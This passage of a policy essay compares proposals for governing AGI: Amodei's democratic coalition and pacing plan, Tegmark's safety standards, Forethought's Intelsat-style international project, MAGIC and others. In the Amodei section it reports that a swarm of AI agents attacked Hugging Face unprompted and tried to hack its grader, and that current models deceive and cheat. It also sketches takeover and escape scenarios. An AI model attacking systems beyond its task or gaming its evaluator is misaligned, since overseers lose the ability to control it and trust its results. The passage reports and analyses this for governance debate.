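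The coalition would also leave out some of the people it most needs to influence. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that universal membership should be part of the design from the start, because an engineered disease would threaten people whatever their government's alignment and a loss of control over AI would not stop at the coalition's borders. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan as an alliance of democracies walling themselves off. Amodei can reply that a group of willing countries could start sooner than a universal body, and that he is prepared to work with adversaries on biological weapons. But chip controls can only limit how much AI outsiders build, and give them no reason to build it carefully.

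### What governments did

Amodei took the proposal to heads of government a few days later. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains on 17 June, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Presidents Trump and Macron attended, along with about a dozen technology executives. Canada responded favourably, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum for testing AI, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

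The American government already had a coalition of its own. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

Pax Silica comes close to the first of Amodei's goals but does little for the others. A pact of this kind can deny chips to China without making anyone's use of AI more democratic. Its membership also shows that Washington cares more about what a partner can contribute to the supply chain than about how it is governed. The members include Qatar and the Emirates, which have the money and energy for large data centres. Amodei had listed undemocratic countries with large data centres among his worries, because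 their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI running in them.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Until the summer of 2026, the strategy was mainly about speed. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, notes that in January Amodei thought slowing AI development was essentially impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow AI development.

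Amodei gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

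He also says he rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could barely act in the world, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He wants a slowdown now because current models deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, which gives researchers something to study. He thinks an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means letting training continue while giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to check.

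The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts the sort of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
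- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

How far the democracies could slow down before any global agreement depends on China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's condition that the slowdown be "limited by the lead" that the democracies' companies have over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants democracies to hold China back by ending sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to it, pursuing smugglers, and preventing it from renting computing power in foreign data centres. He also wants them to protect their labs better and crack down on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model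 on the outputs of a better one. He thinks these steps together could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

Slowing down for safety is compatible with widening the lead, up to a point. Suppose the American companies are a year ahead. They could spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead. If export controls made Chinese companies take three years over progress they would otherwise make in two, the Americans would gain another year and could use some of it for caution. But each month spent on safety shortens the lead by a month, so the democracies can slow down and still widen their lead only if the controls delay China by more than the extra care delays their own companies. They would need a fairly good estimate of how far ahead they were, and by Amodei's reasoning a mistake could be disastrous.

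Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead for safety later, inside a government project. Amodei thinks it should be used for safety now, and wants outside evaluators to verify how companies use the time.

The last step is the hardest to combine with the others. Agreement with China would remove the limit on how far everyone could slow down, so it could be worth more than any number of export controls. Yet Amodei would ask China to accept a slower pace while he tried to increase its disadvantage. A strong American position might persuade Beijing that it cannot win and should negotiate, but it might also convince Beijing that any agreement would make its inferiority permanent. Chips would be the most obvious thing to offer in return, and Amodei doesn't offer them. In November he described the aim as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

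### Speed limits at home

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) deals more with American law than with the coalition. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments by the companies, testing by the government or licensed auditors, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and general pacing of the most advanced models.

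The speed limit is the most precise of these proposals. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The limit would slow an intelligence explosion while still letting people use the new model for other work.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates what this would achieve. He expects a waiting period that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in the models to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about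 four if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic is also delaying the training of a new model by six weeks while its other research continues, which in Lifland's model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks Amodei badly underestimates how much time is needed. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume development only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

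Both accept that the length of their lead limits what democracies can safely do alone, but they disagree about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of careful work is enough, a coalition's lead and some export controls might give it the time it needs. If alignment takes ten years, no plausible lead will be long enough, and agreement with China becomes indispensable. Amodei presents no strong evidence that a year or two would be enough.

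Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. He also wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

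### A race that machines would win

Tegmark made the most serious objection within days of Amodei's first essay, and it applies to any race for AGI, including Aschenbrenner's. He calls the race for AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either reaches AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

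He argues that if the West tries to scale up quickly and win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. In his view, AGI will then arrive before anyone can control it, and its builders will lose power to it along with everyone else, whichever country they are in. He thinks existing alignment methods mostly train models not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He also points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that superhuman AI could take over, and simply predict that this won't happen.

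Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI" as fast as possible, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. He thinks it could provide nearly everything people want from the technology, including new medicines and safer cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Makers of the riskiest systems would have to show a numerical bound on the chance of failure, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. AGI could not meet such a standard, so companies could not deploy it, and the rules would also cover the development of potentially uncontrollable systems. The whole industry would have a reason to work out how to control AGI, because the company that succeeded would make a fortune.

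No treaty would be needed at first. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt these standards out of self-interest, the same reason each refuses to approve dangerous drugs. They could then harmonise their rules and together force other countries to follow.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because banning a dangerous medicine protects a country's people whatever its neighbours do, while a country that bans AGI is still exposed to AGI built elsewhere. It also gives up a great military advantage if AGI turns out to be controllable. So self-interest is enough to stop the American and Chinese governments from building AGI only if both believe that nobody can control it. If Chinese leaders thought there was a fair chance of controlling it, they might build it in secret, and American restraint would have helped them.

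A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that people also disagree about which disaster is more likely. Those who most fear losing control of AI will want to slow down. Amodei may think permanent dictatorship is more likely, and the commenter guessed that he put its chance at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody intervened, against 5 to 25 per cent for catastrophe from AI. If so, a lead could justify considerable extra risk. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, hurrying makes sense when it reduces the chance of permanent dictatorship by more than it increases the chance of losing control. Nobody has measured either effect.

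This is a good reply to the claim that the race can have no winner, but it doesn't remove the danger Tegmark described. The attack on Hugging Face supports his view that capabilities were advancing faster than control, and Amodei has since moved a long way towards him. In 2024 Tegmark proposed safety standards like those for aircraft, and in June 2026 Amodei proposed much the same. Three months later Amodei dropped the emphasis on scaling quickly. They still disagree about what to do if safety tests go badly and China is catching up. Tegmark would keep AGI off the market until someone could guarantee its safety. Amodei would delay only as long as the coalition's lead allowed, so under enough pressure the coalition would go ahead with a system it did not fully trust.

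### Beijing's reply and Anthropic's interests

China's commerce ministry responded to the September essay as if it were American policy, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Chinese specialists went into more detail in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that global pacing will require China's cooperation while also wanting to restrict China's chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that cheap Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's closed ones, and that keeping Chinese companies away from American technology therefore protects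 its business. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei, argued that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary firm, which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

Americans made similar criticisms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his ambitions, since Anthropic was leading the industry and preparing to go public without delay. He says every proposal in the plan benefits the company. He also doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent, because bank supervisors get their influence from the law, while the evaluators would depend on Anthropic for access and could earn far more by joining it. He suggests they may end up like the auditors who failed to stop Enron.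 Shultz considers distillation a commercial problem that Amodei has presented as a threat to national security.

The charge of self-interest is a reason to examine each proposal, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong, because a company can profit from a policy that is also right. Restricting Chinese competitors and preventing distillation clearly help Anthropic. Liability for harm, a government power to block its models and a compulsory wait before using them for research would all burden it, though less if its rivals faced the same rules. Chhabra told the Senate that in 2025 Anthropic had become the only leading AI company to refuse its models to majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, which must have lost it some customers. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is too strong, because Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in June. Karpf's point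 about evaluators is better, though Amodei's November proposal to require them by law partly meets it.

The criticisms of Amodei's reasoning about China matter more. Shultz says Amodei assumes without evidence that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of their AI, even though China is the country the United States most needs to cooperate with on this. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need strong AI to defend themselves, but asks what it would mean for China to lead. An advantage on benchmarks becomes military power only with minerals, factories, energy and trained people, and the United States and China lead in different ones.

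Bauschard also accuses Amodei of treating AI as hard to control in American hands and obedient in Chinese ones. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks". Bauschard is more convincing on how Beijing would see an overwhelming American lead. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became durable. Since much of the coalition's chip supply comes from Taiwan, a strategy that increased that danger could deprive the coalition of chips it relies on.

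### If the whole world joined

Amodei holds most firmly to the premise of advantage, one of the four behind the older argument. He thinks a coalition with only a slight edge could neither contain autocracies nor risk slowing down. He is less consistent about permanence. In 2024 he thought a temporary lead would be enough, because other countries would use that time to join. But he also hoped for an "eternal 1991", and he fears that if a dictatorship got ahead, its rule might never end.

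He thinks the world needs common rules on dangerous uses of AI, and expects governments to agree on them without a higher authority. He is the least trusting of the writers who want a single side to lead, because he would restrict his own government's and industry's use of AI as well as China's. Dividing power among several democracies adds some protection, but only if more than one of them has advanced AI and the chips to run it. If nearly all the best models and data centres are American, the coalition's other members will have little power to restrain Washington.

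A coalition that included every country would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if it kept Amodei's promise of full national authority. It would have no single agency making decisions at the highest level, and no say over taxes or territory. A member could leave and try to build dangerous AI, and the others would have to decide separately how to respond. But Bostrom was also willing to count as a singleton a world in which all advanced cultures shared the same basic values, and a coalition whose members had sincerely adopted common standards might come close to that.

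The coalition would also become a singleton if its chip controls were so effective that no country could build advanced AI without its supplies, and any member that broke the rules would lose them. The members could then prevent every serious challenge to their collective supremacy, whatever their treaty said about sovereignty. If they decided jointly whom to cut off, and the decision bound even the United States, the coalition itself would be the singleton. The United States would be the singleton instead if it could cut off the other members and no one could cut it off.

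## The case for one international project to build AGI

Several governments would jointly own or direct an international project to build AGI, whereas Amodei's coalition would leave the work to private companies, most of them American. Supporters of an international project hope that a developer with no serious competitors could take the time to be careful, and that shared control would stop any one country from using the AGI to dominate the rest.

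The most detailed plan is "Intelsat for AGI", the core of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). It is named after Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought calls most of the series work in progress and doesn't currently plan to take the research further.

### Three kinds of project

People use similar names for three different kinds of project. One is a joint venture, in which governments pool money, chips and researchers to build AGI and share what it earns. Another is a monopoly, in which only an international body may do dangerous research. That body might spend years on safety and never build AGI. The third, a "CERN for AI", would be a shared laboratory like the European centre for particle physics near Geneva, and other laboratories would remain free to compete with it. The survey *International Institutions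 for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) includes a project of this kind that would bring leading researchers together to work on safety.

Much of the confusion about an international AGI project comes from comparing it to CERN, which cannot stop others from doing the same research. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a monopoly. The essay *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* likens this consortium to CERN, but also calls for making it illegal for anyone else to do the same high-risk research. CERN has the only Large Hadron Collider because nobody else has paid for one. AI companies already pay for their own data centres, so without a ban, a shared laboratory would operate alongside theirs. Its safety research might help everyone, but the laboratory would do little to slow a race.

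Forethought proposes a joint venture whose members also agree to ban rival projects. This makes the plan more ambitious than either a CERN for AI or an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would build nothing itself.

### A tentative case

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He compares an international project, led by democracies and including the United States, with three alternatives.

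An American government project would be quicker to run and easier to keep secret than one that included allies. But allies could restrain American power, which would reduce the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, and their resources might lengthen the lead, leaving more time for caution. Regulated private companies would innovate more and concentrate power less, but they would probably race each other and have weaker security. A United Nations project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, though MacAskill thinks it is less feasible and worries about deadlock in the Security Council and concessions to authoritarian governments.

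He believes most of the benefit comes from two features, a monopoly on developing AGI and a check against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. He expects a coalition of democracies to provide the check because each government would fear the others and insist on safeguards. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, he adds, so the median leader of a coalition is much less likely to want to than a single leader picked at random. This is a good argument if the median leader has real power, but under his plan the United States would make most decisions.

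MacAskill thinks the specifics of his proposal are almost certainly wrong, and offers them to give people something definite to criticise. He worries about how unusual the arrangement would be, poor decisions by a bureaucracy, and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note, because he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If both are true, a monopoly would have much smaller benefits.

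### What happened with satellites

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that satellites are a useful precedent because, like AGI, they were mainly commercial but also strategically important. In 1960 AT&T, which handled nearly all international calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a worldwide satellite system. Its medium-altitude satellites would have needed expensive ground stations, and most of the traffic was with Europe. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that would reach developing countries and help keep them from becoming communist. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to build a satellite network with other nations.

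Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 per cent of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

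Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. Its members privatised it in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business.

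The United States did this under little pressure. It had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone, and it committed itself to an international system before consulting its allies. This history shows that a dominant country may accept limits on its control when it wants other countries' goodwill, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might make goodwill unnecessary. The American armed forces also set up their own satellites, so they gave up little by sharing the civilian network.

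Forethought concedes that AGI's military uses would make sharing it harder, and suggests giving only a few founding members full access. It also points out that the United States needs foreign technology for AI chips, which it did not for its satellites, and this gives allies something to bargain with. However, it notes that the satellite talks were quick partly because the Europeans had so little bargaining power.

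### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip supply chain depends on. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, but Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

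The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and would eventually build superintelligence. Members could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations only with the project's permission and under oversight to check that they were not teaching it to automate AI research.

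Countries outside the project that respected the limit would be "in good standing". They would get a share of the profits, restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

MacAskill adds two physical safeguards against the United States seizing the project once AGI exists. Half of the computing power would be outside America, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds to agree. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that hides a key as one point on a curve and gives each party another point. With nine founders, any six could reconstruct the curve by combining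 their points, and five points would reveal nothing about the key.

Encryption protects a stored model much better than a running one, because the project has to decrypt the weights to use them. Whoever controlled the building could then try to copy them. MacAskill also admits that the United States might refuse the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own, which would leave the American chips running.

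### Counting the votes

The draft treaty gives the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them, an average of just under 2 per cent each. It reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing. New members and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get none.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. These include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy it or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty. The other countries could not pass a major decision against American opposition, since together they have only 48 per cent of the equity. The United States might also need their support to pass one, depending on which shares carry votes.

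| Who votes | US share of votes | What the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| The nine founders only | 77.6% | Nothing more |
| Founders and the reserved 10% | 67.5% | Nothing more |
| Founders and new member countries that buy all 23% | 57.8% | Holders of another 8% of the equity |
| Everyone, with countries buying all 23% | 52% | Holders of another 14.7% of the equity |

MacAskill evidently has the last case in mind, because he says the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. In that case, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just above the 66.7 per cent they need. If one founder of average size voted no, the rest would need support from newer members. But at the start nobody would yet have bought the other shares, and companies might buy many of them later. Either way, the United States could pass a major decision alone, and could even rewrite the treaty.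 If the treaty instead required two-thirds of all equity, including unsold and company-owned shares, any founder of average size could block a major decision at the start.

MacAskill's main proposal fixes most of this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, could block a decision however little equity they held. The draft treaty leaves this condition out, perhaps by oversight. Without it, the allies' influence could depend on who happened to buy shares. Intelsat avoided the problem by requiring votes in addition to the American ones.

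### A narrower ban and a one-month convention

A ban on all advanced AI outside the project would also stop companies from building useful systems. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* therefore proposes a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at particular abilities. These are chiefly the abilities to automate AI research or chip design, which could set off an intelligence explosion. Companies could still build other powerful systems. Governments would subsidise AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting, analysing policy, or finding agreements that benefit both sides.

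The draft treaty adopts part of this idea by allowing outside training under inspection. Few companies can afford such large runs, so inspectors could test each model several times during training or work inside the company. Deciding which models to prohibit is difficult because AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and planning experiments, and a model that is good at these for other purposes may be good at AI research too. Forethought accepts that outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with a little more training, and that this could make the approach unworkable.

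The series also makes a smaller proposal that could precede any joint project. Governments would agree in advance on signs that an intelligence explosion was about to begin, such as benchmark results and levels of investment. A panel of experts would decide when AI had reached that point. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for one month and hold a convention, to which countries that verifiably paused as well could send delegates. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital minds.

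The United States could probably stop for a month without losing its lead. The convention should meet while other countries can still threaten to withhold equipment or retaliate, because afterwards they might have no way to enforce the treaties. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could put further development under international control.

The plan works best if the intelligence explosion takes months or a few years. If it took days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it were very slow, ordinary diplomacy could handle it. The panel would also find it hard to decide when the explosion had started, because progress that speeds up gradually has no obvious starting point. Based on Amodei's account of 2026, some experts might say it is already time to meet.

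### MAGIC and A Narrow Path

The MAGIC consortium would put safety ahead of building powerful systems. Its members would prohibit everyone else from using more than a fixed amount of computation to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, since they already track how much computing their customers use. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

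The laboratory's researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to make provably safe versions. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded. The first products would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which members could share at almost no cost. The site would have no internet connection and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Researchers who leaked secrets could go to prison. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), adds that a worldwide cap on computing would let the laboratory do this work without racing anyone.

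Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Better algorithms will let people build dangerous models with less computation, so the limit on it would have to keep falling. Safer designs may be slower and less capable. A single secret laboratory would probably make less progress than many groups trying different approaches, and they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this, beyond imagining that the United States and a few others might pass national bans first.

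Some people who support a global cap oppose the exemption for MAGIC. If nobody knows how to control a system of a certain size, it could escape from an international laboratory as easily as from a company. If training above the cap is safe, other countries will ask why they can't do it. The best reply is that MAGIC would stop and wait whenever it could not prove that its work was safe. But nobody has produced such a proof for a system like GPT-4, so MAGIC might never get beyond its first stage if it applied this rule honestly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances, with no joint project to build AGI, while people keep using today's safe applications.

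*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, comes closer to this. It starts with national laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International bodies would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those limits. Only after that would scientists work out how to build transformative AI that people can control. The plan keeps an international research body, called GUARD, but does not make it the main institution, whereas MAGIC centred on its laboratory.

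MacAskill's proposal is nearly the opposite of Forethought's plan on timing. He wants the joint project to begin very large training runs fairly soon, while a government could still afford to outspend everyone. If trends continue, he says, the largest run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. He knows these runs would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this because the project could then stop and start as it chose. The plan makes sense only if the project pulls ahead of everyone else. If a rival kept up, the larger runs would speed up the race without gaining any time.

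### Shares in place of a public project

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI, rather than an intergovernmental developer, and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and protection against seizure of their assets, and would work within rules set by their home government. Countries could add international agreements where useful and achievable. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect, but thinks it is more inclusive and practical than a Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat for AI, especially if AGI is near.

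A foreign government that owned part of an American AI company would gain from the company's success and have less reason to sabotage it. The main advantage of this arrangement is that companies, shares and stock markets already exist, so the government would not first need to win a seat on a board of governors.

But shares mainly protect income. Company law gives foreign investors little influence over a government that decides to use the AI for military purposes, and a government strong enough to ignore its allies could probably ignore shareholders' rights too. Most people in the world also have little money to invest. MacAskill would set aside 5 per cent of equity to be divided equally among countries in good standing and another 5 per cent by population. These allocations are small, but they don't depend on anyone's savings.

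Other proposals combine a joint project with elements of the rival strategies. Belfield (2025) proposes building an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies in stages in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The partnership would run a pilot, increase investment according to the results, absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. This is more cautious than signing a complete treaty at the outset, but the partnership would seek adversaries' agreement only after the merger had made them most nervous.

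A newer plan, *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, would give an international organisation control of computing resources. Its streamlined decision-making would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled two industries essential to war in the 1950s. The plan builds on MAGIC and adds the threat that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

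### Would the United States and China join?

Any proposal that includes the United States needs a reason for it to share something it might build alone. The incentives MacAskill proposes are shared costs, foreign researchers and priority access to scarce chips. He adds that allies could threaten to withhold lithography machines or supply China instead, keep American AI out of their markets, or build a project of their own, as Europeans built Airbus to compete with Boeing. Some countries might even threaten to attack data centres.

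He admits that many of these threats are far outside current politics, but says that countries would act differently if they expected to lose all their power. That is plausible, but only if leaders believe in an intelligence explosion, and MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. The American government's conduct in 2026 suggests that it sees little need for such a bargain. It already gets allies' help with the supply chain through Pax Silica, without having to give anyone a vote on how American companies build AI.

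The founding of the United Nations gives some reason to prepare anyway. In their *Research note on the UN Charter*, van der Merwe and Hadshar describe how the United States stayed out of the League of Nations because President Wilson could not get two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it. Roosevelt brought Republicans into the planning of the United Nations early. State Department officials began work in 1939 and had a draft with all the basic features of the Charter by the end of 1943, so a plan was ready when the war made leaders willing to act. In return, the great powers demanded and got a veto, which they soon used so widely that the organisation was fairly ineffectual throughout the Cold War.

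An international project may have to give the United States extra votes to get it to join, which may leave the other members with little control. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) suggests that the International Seabed Authority failed to get the United States to join because it would not give larger countries more votes, though the survey is rough and draws partly on conversations with language models.

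China's position is even harder. MacAskill assumes that Washington would refuse to accept China as a founder but would invite it to join later. If China bought the whole 23 per cent available to new members, it still could not block a major decision, which would take a third of the votes. Even with all of the reserved 10 per cent, it would have only 33 per cent. To join, it would have to submit its largest training runs to a project in which the United States held a majority. Chinese leaders who reject Amodei's coalition as a bid for hegemony would probably see this project as another.

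MacAskill argues that China would also gain by staying outside in good standing, with a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty. That is more than Amodei now offers, and it could reduce the incentive to race. But the promise would be as hard to enforce as Aschenbrenner's offer to Beijing. The MAGIC proposal is better on this point because it suggests that the United States and China could champion the consortium together. Both countries already belong to ITER, the international fusion project, along with Russia, India and the European Union. ITER shows that they can share a difficult technology when nobody expects to use it for conquest.

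The Soviet Union's absence from Intelsat hardly mattered because a small rival satellite network did Intelsat no harm, but a small rival AGI project that ignored safety could harm everyone. A joint AGI project that left out China would therefore still need export controls, a large lead or a separate agreement. It would also need some way to check that nobody was training a dangerous model in secret.

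### Slowness and a single point of failure

Governments find it easier to join an organisation that decides by unanimity, because nobody can outvote them, but such organisations are slow. Security organisations are especially likely to require unanimity. Members of an AGI project might also ask for it and end up too slow to respond to a system that improves every week.

Forethought proposes giving the other members a say only on a few important questions, while the United States runs the project day to day and a company does the technical work. A small group could sign interim agreements first, as the founders of Intelsat did within two years of the American satellite law. But that law passed before any private company had a working global network, whereas an AGI project would have to take over from companies that have already spent enormous sums and whose shareholders would want compensation.

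The limits on allied control also make it harder to catch mistakes. Routine training decisions could matter as much as formal votes on a model's values, and the allies might learn of them too late. With only one project, a flaw its staff overlook could end up in every advanced system in the world, and no competitor would have tried another method. A thief would also have only one target. MacAskill can reply that a single project could be guarded much better than several companies and would have less reason to release a model before testing was finished.

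An international project might also not remain the only AGI project. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, which considers how knowledge might spread from a multinational project, one participant suggests restricting membership, requiring strict security, and sharing only encrypted pieces of the weights. Including many countries would also leave fewer with a reason to build their own. The participant, who supports a monopoly, adds that some spread might be good because it would keep power from concentrating.

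### Trust through institutions

Supporters of an international project go further than Aschenbrenner or Amodei in arguing that some decisions about superintelligence, such as when to deploy it and whom it should obey, are too important to leave to competing companies or countries. They disagree with one another about how much one body should decide. MAGIC would control all advanced AI development, the narrower version of Forethought's plan would control mainly the automation of AI research, and Bostrom's model has no single developer.

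Yudkowsky had hoped to secure trust through the values built into the AI, whereas MacAskill relies on votes, divided keys and kill switches, so that no government has to trust another's good intentions. The AI's values still matter, and under the draft treaty members would set limits on them by a two-thirds vote, for example to prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person. These limits would protect people only if the members' engineers knew how to build them in.

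One advantage of institutions over values fixed in a machine is that people can correct them later. MacAskill's treaty would be interim, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends a time limit for the same reason, since the first project might grow into a world government. Intelsat is only a partly encouraging precedent. When the United States promised in 1964 to renegotiate it, everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, and by 1973 the country had to accept a smaller vote. The lead of a country that ran a successful AGI project might grow instead, and it would then need its partners less at the second negotiation than at the first.

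## The case for deterrence between rival powers

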